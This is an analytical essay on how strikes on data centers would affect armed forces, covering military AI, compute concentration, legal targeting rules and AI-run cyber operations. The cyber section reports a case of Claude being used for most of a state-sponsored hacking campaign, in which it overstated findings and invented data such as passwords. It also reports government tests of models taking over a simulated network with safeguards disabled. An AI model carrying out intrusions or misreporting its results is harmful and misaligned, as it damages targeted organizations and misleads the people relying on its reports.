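The main American military cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The Pentagon signed it in December 2022 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which share up to $9 billion of work through 2028, according to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*. The contract covers all classification levels. The Department of the Navy (2026) lists private infrastructure and dedicated connections among the contract's benefits, because they make a single failure less likely to cut off the military.

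The next version should bring in more suppliers. A notice on FedOps, a site that lists federal contracts, divides it into one part for the largest cloud companies, one for software and smaller cloud providers, and one for innovators and small businesses. MeriTalk reported that in August 2025 an official expected to award it early in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. More suppliers could mean more buildings, and so a lower *c*. But small software companies often rent their computers from Amazon or Microsoft, so the added suppliers may still depend on the same few sites.

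Some of the Pentagon's unclassified cloud work shares buildings with civilian customers, but cloud companies run separate sites for secret and top-secret data. Amazon, for example, has had two top-secret regions since 2021, more than a thousand miles apart. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) is therefore too broad in saying that the Pentagon's cloud runs on the same commercial infrastructure as banks and ride-hailing apps.

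The best-known AI program in this system is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find vehicles and buildings in drone video. Palantir, an American data company, built much of the current software. The software puts satellite images, video and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets and helps officers assign them to units that can fire.

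A US Army targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven raised the number of targets one person could approve in an hour from 30 to as many as 80. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army team of about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed roughly 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

These figures imply very different values of *e*. If Maven failed, the officer would approve about 60 percent fewer targets. But if 20 people had to do by hand what once took 2,000, they would get through only about 1 percent of the work. The first figure covers only final approval, while the second covers the whole process of finding and choosing targets. An army that has reassigned the other 1,980 people cannot get them back in a crisis, so its dependence on the software may grow each year even if the software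 stays the same.

In the 2026 war with Iran, AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026). Kahn cites reports that the military also used Anthropic's Claude to identify targets and simulate battles. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, although the government had just declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company. The Pentagon evidently did not want to lose Claude suddenly during a war, but his decision does not show how many fewer targets it would have hit without it.

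### Ukraine and China

Ukraine protects Delta, its main command software, by keeping the servers out of Russia's reach. Delta collects reports from drones, sensors and soldiers on a shared map that units can open on a phone or laptop. In February 2023 the Ukrainian government allowed the military to host Delta's cloud abroad to protect it from missiles and cyberattacks. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that Ukraine had already moved critical government and banking systems out of the country in 2022.

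This casts doubt on what Russian commentators said about the strikes. After Russia hit the De Novo data center in Kyiv, a military expert predicted in Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026) that the attack would "significantly affect operations", especially the processing of intelligence. Sputnik is owned by the Russian state, and the expert spoke within hours of the attack, before anyone could have measured its effects. De Novo may have hosted other military software, but at least one important Ukrainian system, Delta, did not depend on the building.

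China's forces buy much of their AI from private companies. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study from Georgetown University, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment and found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. But a software contract does not show whether the army runs the software in the supplier's data center or on its own machines. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba, which runs China's largest commercial cloud, of helping the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation.

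### Moving the work after a strike

A commercial customer that loses one site can restart at another, within minutes if it keeps a running copy there and within hours or days if it has only a backup. Armed forces can do the same, but classified work can move only to government-approved sites, so most of the commercial cloud's spare capacity can't be used for the most sensitive work. An attacker might therefore do more military damage by destroying a few government-only sites than by destroying a much larger number of commercial ones.

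Suppose a military has three government-only sites, each with capacity for 100 units of work and currently handling 60. If it loses one site, the other two can take over all the work, and *c* is zero. If it loses two, the last site can handle only 100 of the 180 units, and *c* rises to 0.44. If the military then dropped its least urgent jobs, *c* would overstate the harm. It could also have paid to keep more capacity idle beforehand.

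Israel's army has already had to leave a commercial provider in wartime. It had turned to outside clouds partly because its own servers overloaded when it invaded Gaza in October 2023, according to the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Unit 8200, one of its intelligence units, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. After the press exposed the arrangement, the unit moved the data elsewhere, apparently within days, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to *The Guardian*. Microsoft then cut off some of the unit's services in the autumn of 2025.

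The unit therefore seems to have kept its archive, but only because it had time to copy the data before losing access. A missile strike would leave no time for copying, and the unit would lose anything it had stored only in that building.

### Tasks that stop, slow down or continue

If no other site can take over, the effect depends on the task. The following table is a judgment based on how each task is done, and a particular army might do better or worse.

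| Task | What soldiers can do without the servers | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching thousands of hours of video or calls | Watch or listen to a tiny sample | Mostly stops |
| Training or updating large AI models | Keep using the old version | Stops |
| Finding and approving new targets | Compare images and reports by hand | Slows sharply |
| Moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts | Use phones, saved lists and paper forms | Slows |
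| Sharing a map of the battlefield | Use radios and the last saved copy | Slows, and gets worse as the copy ages |
| Firing at targets already chosen | Use stored coordinates | Continues |

Manual methods work only if people still know how to use them. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because the Navy worried that an enemy could disrupt GPS. A staff that has never planned supply convoys without software would have to learn how during a crisis.

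A wartime outage in Ukraine gives a rough idea of what happens at the front when a commercial service fails. Ukrainian units connect to their command software largely through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. On July 24, 2025, a software failure in Starlink's core network took the service down for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said it was down along the entire front. According to Reuters, crews flew combat missions without their usual video feeds and used attack drones for reconnaissance.

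Fighting continued, but commanders could see less of it. The Atlantic Council (2026) warns that if Ukraine lost Starlink for good, its current way of fighting would collapse within days. A two-and-a-half-hour outage is too short to test that warning. Losing Starlink would be worse than losing a single data center, because it would cut units off from every remote server and disrupt their calls and messages.

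An army can sometimes approve fewer targets and still do as much damage. Suppose an air force has enough aircraft and missiles to strike 200 targets a day, and its officers can approve 400 a day with software and 150 without. The approval rates have the same ratio as the ones the targeting officer gave Bloomberg. With the software, the force strikes 200 targets a day, the most its weapons allow. Without the software, it strikes 150. Approvals fall by 62.5 percent but strikes fall by only 25 percent, so *e* is 0.25.

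*e* would be 0.625 if there were enough weapons for 400 strikes a day, and zero if there were enough for only 100. Software is therefore most valuable at the start of a large air campaign, when a rich country has more weapons ready than its staff can find targets for.

The value of *e* also depends on the kind of target. A government retaliating for a strike on its data centers could begin with ports, air bases and refineries that its planners had located years before, so *e* for that first wave would be close to zero. Hunting mobile missile launchers requires fresh intelligence every hour, so *e* would be much higher. Losing compute would therefore reduce an army's ability to defeat its enemy more than its ability to punish it, and *d*, the disarming share, covers only the ability to punish.

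In the imaginary country used earlier to calculate *d*, conventional forces made up a quarter of all retaliatory power. If *e* were 0.25 and *c* were 0.44, these forces would add about 0.03 to *d*. Even if *e* were 0.625 and the forces lost every computer they used, they would add only about 0.16.

### Putting data centers near the fighting

The computers that an army needs most urgently may also be the easiest for an enemy to reach. Data takes time to travel, so armed forces like to process it near where they will use it. For that reason, Just Security's article on the Iranian attacks suggests that any military use of Amazon's Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data. Similarly, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that companies want to run commercial AI models close to their users but can train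 them almost anywhere. The value of *c* could therefore be high for forces fighting in the Gulf or the western Pacific even if it were near zero for those based in the United States.

Brookings doubts that protecting data centers would solve the problem, because reinforced buildings, jammers and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones or protect off-site power supplies. A host government cannot guarantee by contract that a data center won't be bombed. Brookings also warns that if enough of America's computing moved abroad, the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the host countries. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that strikes on data centers can spread a war across borders.

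An enemy might cut off access to data centers without bombing them. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, point to the fast-growing data center hub in Johor, Malaysia, next to Singapore. They find it hard to imagine China attacking Malaysia, but think that in a regional war China might press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centers there. China might also try to restrict the flow of data to Singapore, which gives the US military logistical support. They suggest that an army invading Taiwan might try to capture intact the AI data centers that companies are building in the south of the island, which would transfer the compute from Taiwan to China if it succeeded.

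Vogt and Kollars want commanders to treat data centers as key terrain and plan how to defend them. Their case is strongest for the few sites that forces could not replace during a war. Air defenses around an ordinary commercial campus could backfire, because a missile battery is a military target by its nature and would make the campus look like one too.

### When a data center is a lawful target

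The law of armed conflict treats every object as either a military objective, which an enemy may attack subject to further rules, or a civilian object, which an enemy may not attack. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective by two conditions. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

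Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, explains the test in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. A building can meet it even if most of its use is civilian. If a data center runs an army's targeting software on a few racks and serves banks on the rest, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective. Schmitt prefers the minority view that the civilian part stays protected if the attacker can identify and hit the military part alone.

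The table applies the test to some typical cases, following Schmitt's primer and Just Security's article on the Iranian attacks.

| The data center | Military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs an army's targeting software now | Yes |
| Trained a model the army uses, but does no military work now | No |
| Belongs to a company with a military contract that uses other buildings | No |
| Will soon host military work, according to reliable intelligence | Yes, once the evidence is strong enough |
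| Could someday host military work | No |
| Earns money that helps pay for the war | Most states say no; the United States might say yes |

The last row reflects an old dispute over what counts as a military objective. The United States includes objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, such as oil for export. Schmitt and most states reject this because almost any productive business could then become a target.

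Under the rules in the second and fifth rows, a state planning a denial strike on a rival's training cluster would need good evidence that the army was using the site or definitely would. A general fear of what the finished model might do would not be enough. These rules cover only how a state fights, while the UN Charter governs whether it may start a war over a rival's AI project.

Even if a data center passes the test, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" it anticipates. Just Security's article on the Iranian attacks argues that destroying one of several copies of military data still brings a definite advantage, but a small one, because the enemy can use the others. The lower *c* is, the harder it is to justify harm to civilians.

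The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count harm to civilian servers inside a military objective if it cannot hit one part without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that this harm does count, and that the attacker must also look for a less damaging method, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone. Cyberattacks are not always that precise. In April 2024 hackers linked to Ukraine's security service destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center and disrupted companies in aerospace, oil and telecoms, according to War on the Rocks.

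An attacker that is unsure whether a building is civilian must generally presume that it is. Iran's statement that it struck Amazon's sites to identify their military role therefore weakens its case, because it should have known their role before it fired. Its later declaration that eighteen technology companies were legitimate targets is flawed because, as Schmitt stresses, the law requires each object to be judged separately. Proof that an army uses one Microsoft building does not show that it uses another.

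Russia's claim that data centers process intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces has the same weakness, because it may be true of some data centers but not of the ones Russia bombed. Ukraine also cannot defend its own attacks as a response to Russia's, because both countries have joined the protocol, which forbids attacks on civilian objects even as reprisals.

Schmitt and Marko Milanovic, another professor of international law, examined both sides' arguments in Just Security's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026). According to ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet with an interest in publicizing criticism of Ukraine, they concluded that Ukraine had offered no confirmation that the sites it hit in Russia served a military purpose. Still, the conclusion fits the test Schmitt set out in July, under which Ukraine would need evidence about each site it struck. Disrupting Russian civilians'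 lives or pressuring Moscow to negotiate would not count as a military advantage.

Governments can make these judgments easier by keeping military and civilian work in separate buildings. That may also help them meet the defender's duty to protect civilians, the subject of Just Security's *Data Centers at War* (2026). But separation, like the distinct hardware that Vaynman and Volpe propose, would make the military sites easier to target and leave an enemy with fewer legal doubts about attacking them.

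Shared buildings also make it harder to keep a strike limited. Suppose a government bombs a rival's AI campus only to delay its next model. To defend the attack legally, it has to argue that the campus was helping the rival's armed forces. But to keep the rival from escalating, it would rather say that it had left those forces alone. If it makes the legal argument, the rival's generals will take it as an announcement that the government has begun attacking their ability to fight.

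## AI already in the field: copied models and dispersed computing

Bombing a data center does not destroy copies of a model that a rival has already stored on other machines. The weights of even a very large model fit on a drive the size of a phone, so finding enough chips to run a copy is usually harder than storing it.

### How many chips a finished model needs

To run a model, chips have to hold its weights in memory. The weights consist of individual numbers called parameters, so

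memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers can round each parameter of a finished model to half a byte, usually with only a small loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then takes up 500 gigabytes (GB). A four-terabyte drive can hold eight copies, and a 10-gigabit connection can send one to another city in under seven minutes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, so the model fits on one machine with 628 GB to spare. At two bytes per parameter, the model would take up 2,000 GB and need two machines.

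But the server must also keep a working record of every conversation, which grows with each token (a word or piece of a word). If the record takes up 100 kilobytes per token, a chat of 10,000 tokens needs 1 GB, and the server can handle about 600 chats at once. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, might accumulate a million tokens of documents and notes. That would take up 100 GB, so the server could run only six such agents at once.

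Speed is another limit. The eight chips can read about 38 terabytes a second from memory, enough to read 500 GB of weights about 77 times a second. If the model uses all its weights for every token, each conversation gets at most about 77 tokens a second, and an agent needs at least three and a half hours to write a million tokens of reasoning. Many large models are faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

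Commercial services give a rough idea of how many people a chip can serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its performance. It estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, roughly half of them for inference, and served around one billion people. That is about one inference chip for every 1,150 users, or 9,200 users per eight-chip server. If an intelligence analyst needed fifty times as much computing as the average user, one server could support about 180 analysts, so a few racks could be enough for a military headquarters.

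If each server ran six long-running agents, 10,000 agents would need about 13,000 chips. That is less than 1 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI now puts at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. A million agents would need 1.3 million chips, or about 90 percent of Colossus 2. An armed force could lose most of its country's commercial data center campuses and still have AI for its staff, unless it had come to rely on millions of agents.

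### What is left after the largest sites are gone

Suppose a country has *n* data centers with capacities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. If an attacker destroys the *k* largest, the fraction left is

*R* = 1 − (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ) / (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)

If computing capacity is split equally among ten sites, losing three leaves 70 percent of it. If one site holds half the capacity and the other nine share the rest equally, losing that site and two others leaves only 39 percent.

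Destroying the five largest sites in Epoch AI's mostly American database would remove 28 percent of its 15.7 gigawatts of computing power. Each remaining site has at most 636 megawatts, so an attacker would have to destroy at least eleven sites in all to halve the total. The database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so more than three quarters of the world's total would probably survive even that attack.

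Individual companies are much more exposed. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for whole companies with its estimates for their largest known sites, all for around the end of 2025.

| Company | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Left after losing the largest site | Left after losing the two largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 54% | 9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 61% | 43% |
| Google | 5,000,000 | 96% | 93% |

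These figures are rough. They assume that SpaceXAI and Anthropic were the only users of their largest campuses, and Anthropic's total could have been anywhere from 842,000 to 1.7 million. Google's total, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), covers all the chips the company owns, including those it rents to others. Even so, the differences are large enough that two successful strikes could have nearly shut down SpaceXAI but would hardly have left Google short of chips.

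An attacker needs far fewer weapons to stop one company's next model than to deprive a whole country of compute. The government could respond by giving the bombed company another company's chips. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of a world total of around 20 million, and Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The move would take time, though, because software written for Nvidia chips needs changes to run well on the chips that Google and Amazon design.

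China has less compute, but it is spread more evenly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese organizations have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). About 1.8 million are in China, and Chinese companies rent the rest abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests a similar domestic total of about 2 million, a third of it smuggled.

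Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighteenth of Colossus 2's current capacity. They searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Destroying all three would remove around 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of the AI compute located in China.

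China could lose more compute without being bombed. In a serious crisis, the United States could order American cloud companies to close Chinese accounts and press other countries' companies to do the same. If China lost all its rented compute and its three largest domestic sites, it would have about 55 percent of its original capacity. Losing the rented compute would probably not affect its military, because it would be unwise for a general staff to run secret work on a foreign company's servers.

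The largest AI sites in China and the United States are growing at different rates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is due to reach 3.7 million. But bigger campuses do not necessarily make a country's compute more concentrated if its total compute grows faster. The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025.

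Counting sites can also make a country look safer than it is. China has more than 1,000 data centers of all kinds, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), but many of the new ones are close together. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus planned for 800 megawatts in an industrial zone with 22 data center projects. If neighboring sites depend on the same substations or transmission lines, an attacker could shut down several at once, so the formula should count them as one large site.

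### Weapons that carry their own chips

A drone with AI on board can find its target without a data center. Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer small enough to hold in one hand, in the wreckage of a Russian drone that had chosen its own target and killed three people. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the computer ran object-recognition software.

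Both armies use such drones, largely because jammers can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, usually in the last part of the flight. Software on the drone can lock onto the target beforehand and steer the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A user quoted in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* describes software that can pick out a target a kilometer away before the pilot has seen it.

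The Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in September 2026 that missiles use similar software to navigate without GPS and correct their course, but that the technology can't yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*). Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

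These weapons have a high *e* in the formula for the disarming share, *d*, because they hit far fewer targets without their chips. But *c*, the share of that compute an attacker can destroy by bombing data centers, is practically zero. An attacker would have to destroy the drones themselves, which would be an ordinary attack on the enemy's weapons. Drone crews still need to know where to fly, however, and that information may come from command software in the cloud.

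Larger models can also run on networks with no connection to the internet. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but could not learn from them. Such a system would keep running if every commercial AI campus in the country stopped operating.

Missiles can still destroy an isolated secret network, which may run in only two or three buildings. Putting an eight-chip server at each of, say, a hundred bases would be safer and would take only 800 chips. An attacker would have to bomb all hundred bases to destroy them, which no government could plausibly describe as a limited strike on AI development.

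### How fielded models age

A copied model doesn't change after the day it is copied, while the enemy keeps changing its tactics. Neither Russia nor Ukraine publishes how often it updates its drones' software, but the speed of countermeasures gives some idea of how often they need to. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, went from 70 percent effective at hitting targets when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming.

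Onboard AI should resist jamming better, since it needs neither GPS nor a radio link at the end of the flight. But the enemy can try to fool the camera with decoys, nets, smoke or paint. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, discusses how well decoys work against this kind of guidance.

Crashed drones make it easier for an enemy to study a model's weaknesses. The software that Katola describes was unencrypted, so the investigators could read what it was designed to detect. Putting a model on 10,000 drones protects it very well from bombing but also gives the enemy thousands of chances to recover a copy.

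Suppose a drone's guidance loses half its value every six weeks. It would have 89 percent of its value after one week, but only 25 percent after twelve. A victim retaliating within days of a strike would hardly notice the loss, but one fighting for months would need updates.

A military might not need a large data center to update the AI in its drones. The programs that recognize vehicles from a drone typically have millions of parameters rather than billions, and engineers can retrain one in hours or days on a single server. They are more likely to run short of recent footage from the front than of chips. Losing the largest AI campuses would do little to stop these updates.

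Analysts can give an old large language model new reports, so it remains useful for summarizing intelligence or drafting plans, but building a better one takes a training cluster. If the attacker's own clusters were still working, its models would keep improving while the victim's stayed about the same. The victim would gradually fall behind in AI, but this would have little effect on its retaliation in the first weeks. Hacking may be an exception, because defenders can repair the flaws that an older model is able to exploit.

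The newest models are also the easiest to lose, because a company may keep the weights of an unreleased model at only a few sites to limit the risk of theft. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site that holds a copy, and the outcomes are independent. The attacker then has a 73 percent chance of eliminating a model stored at three sites, but only a 35 percent chance if it is stored at ten. These odds also assume that the attacker knows about every copy, and a single overlooked drive would be enough to preserve the model.

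A strike has essentially no chance of depriving a rival of models that developers have already published. Everlyn and colleagues name GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among China's recent open-weight releases, which anyone can download. Even if an attacker destroyed every data center in China, Chinese engineers could recover these models from copies abroad.

### Training across distant sites

A victim that lost its largest cluster might also be able to train its next model at several smaller ones. Until recently this was impractical because the sites would have to exchange too much data. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different text, and all the groups combine their corrections to the weights before any takes the next step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that this method requires very fast connections, identical chips and a stable pool of hardware.

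For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per correction, each site would have to send 2,000 GB at every step, or 1.6 terabits a second if a step took ten seconds. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the average falls to 3.2 gigabits a second, which one commercial fiber connection can carry.

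Researchers have since scaled this approach up. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust one another. It has 72 billion parameters, still only about a fourteenth of a trillion. Some of the techniques for using weaker sites are at an earlier stage. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that lets several small sites share one copy of a model and compress the data they exchange, but its experiments went up to only a billion parameters.

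Memory can be an obstacle even when the connections are fast enough. *FoMoE* (2026) points out that each site normally has to hold the entire model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. For models made of many specialized parts, called experts, its method removes the need for every site to keep a full copy.

Leading companies already train models across more than one data center. *FoMoE* reports that Google did so for Gemini 2.5, and *Data Centers 2026*, an industry newsletter's survey of large campuses, describes training across several campuses as a growing industry focus. But a company linking its own sites has an easier job than a government trying to combine what is left of several companies' clusters after an attack. The government would have to make different chips work together, and *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) finds that training across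 institutions over the public internet faces further technical obstacles.

Suppose a training run needs 100 days on a campus with a million chips, and an attacker destroys the campus just before the run starts. The owner has five other sites with 100,000 chips each. Coordinating them wastes a fifth of their capacity, so together they would finish the run in 250 days. The strike would delay the model by 150 days, plus the time needed to prepare the other sites, whereas replacing the campus could take one to three years or more.

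A shorter delay lowers *a*, the share of the feared loss that a strike averts, but has almost no effect on *d*. The attacker could restore the longer delay by bombing all six sites, but the victim would then have to decide whether six simultaneous raids on its territory were aimed only at its AI.

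## AI-run cyber operations and what a strike on compute would stop

An AI agent can break into a network by itself, so the chips it runs on are part of the weapon, whereas targeting software only helps people aim weapons. If a country planned to retaliate mainly with such agents, a first strike on its data centers could prevent much of that retaliation, just as Wohlstetter warned that a surprise attack could destroy bombers on the ground. Cyber forces are the hardest case for the view that compute is a valuable target but not part of a country's ability to retaliate.

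The imaginary country used earlier to calculate *d* had cyber forces with an *e* of 0.5 and a *c* of 0.4, so a strike reduced their effect by a fifth. Whether real forces would lose that much depends largely on timing, because a strike cannot undo work that hackers finished months earlier.

### When an attack needs its chips

A cyber operation has roughly four stages. Hackers find flaws in the software a target uses, get into its network, move through the network to the systems they want to reach, and then steal data or shut something down. The whole operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack.

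| Stage | Computing needed if AI does the work | Can hackers finish it before a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Heavy, since models search huge amounts of code | Yes, but the software's makers may fix the flaws |
| Getting in | Modest for one target, heavy for thousands | Yes, but defenders may discover the access |
| Moving through the network | Modest for one target, heavy for thousands | Yes, but defenders may discover the access |
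| Causing damage | Usually very little | They can prepare it, but give the order during the crisis |

The last stage of a cyberattack can need little computing. In December 2015, hackers working without AI cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. They had been inside the power companies' networks for months, and on the day of the attack they opened the circuit breakers by remote control.

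Finding flaws is the stage where large data centers help most, but its results are easy to store. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 948 of 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had managed 166. A military with a similar model could keep hundreds of exploits on a laptop and would still have them if it lost every data center in the country.

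The exploits would eventually stop working as the flaws they rely on were fixed. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious new flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, and Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. If both sides search the same software with similar models, each will keep fixing flaws that the other has saved up. A country that lost its compute could use its stockpile of exploits in the first weeks but would have trouble replenishing it later.

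### A spying campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state using AI agents to hack. In mid-September 2025 the company found that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It could see only what the group did with Claude, so its account may leave out work done with other tools.

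Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and an operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At the midpoints of those ranges, one operator could have kept up with about 25 such jobs at once.

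If the hackers had lost Claude halfway through, they could have done perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the work in the same time, or less, because it worked at speeds no human could match. That suggests an *e* of 0.8 to 0.9 for new break-ins of this kind. But people who can attack only a few targets will pick the most valuable ones, so the damage would fall less than the amount of work. Some of Claude's work was also worthless, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work. Operators therefore had to check its claims.

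The campaign also suggests that a strike on the hackers' home country might do little to stop such operations. Claude is an American company's service, so bombing every data center in China would not have shut it down. Anthropic could cut the hackers off much more easily, and it banned their accounts as it identified them over the next ten days. In a war, American companies would presumably look harder for such users and act faster, so no military could count on a rival's model for retaliation. After its first break-ins, the group also appears to have given other teams lasting access to the systems it had broken into, and those teams may not have needed Claude.

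More recent intrusions may fit the same pattern. According to *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026), American officials believe that hackers used an AI-powered framework called ARTEX to break into the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture, and they suspect a link to China.

### What the newest models can do without help

The models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than the one in Anthropic's report. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It has stronger security than an easier simulation, The Last Ones, and doesn't include a weak route like the one the designers left there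 for models to find.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The median cost of a successful attack was about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

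AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. But a government running its own model could turn them off too. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, as if someone had already broken in. The test is therefore better evidence of how well models can spread through a network from access planted earlier than of how well they can break in from outside.

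If an hour on one chip costs $3, then $168 buys seven hours on a server with eight chips. By this rough estimate, attacking 1,000 networks like Zero Energy at once would take about 8,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Real networks would probably take more, because nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presented a set of test networks in June, found that AI agents' results varied widely between runs and that the agents left warning signs when the network had defenses. The Astra models have since been far more reliable, but in tests without defenders to notice them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC observed in March that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. An agent that sets off an alarm may have to start again elsewhere, which uses more chips, or may lose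 the target for good.

### Access that hackers planted years ago

A country can avoid much of this work during a crisis by breaking in beforehand. The United States says China has done so through a group called Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies said the group was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure if a major crisis or conflict broke out, and that it had been inside some networks for at least five years. China has denied any involvement.

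*Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the campaign from mid-2021 and lists communications, utilities, transportation and government among its targets, on the American mainland and on Guam, an island with major US bases. On either date, the first break-ins came before AI agents could do such work, so the hackers did not need an AI data center to get in, and they would not need one to give the final order.

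American efforts to remove Volt Typhoon have not ended its campaign. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks, and cites sources who say it also affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the hackers used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to get into hundreds of infrastructure networks.

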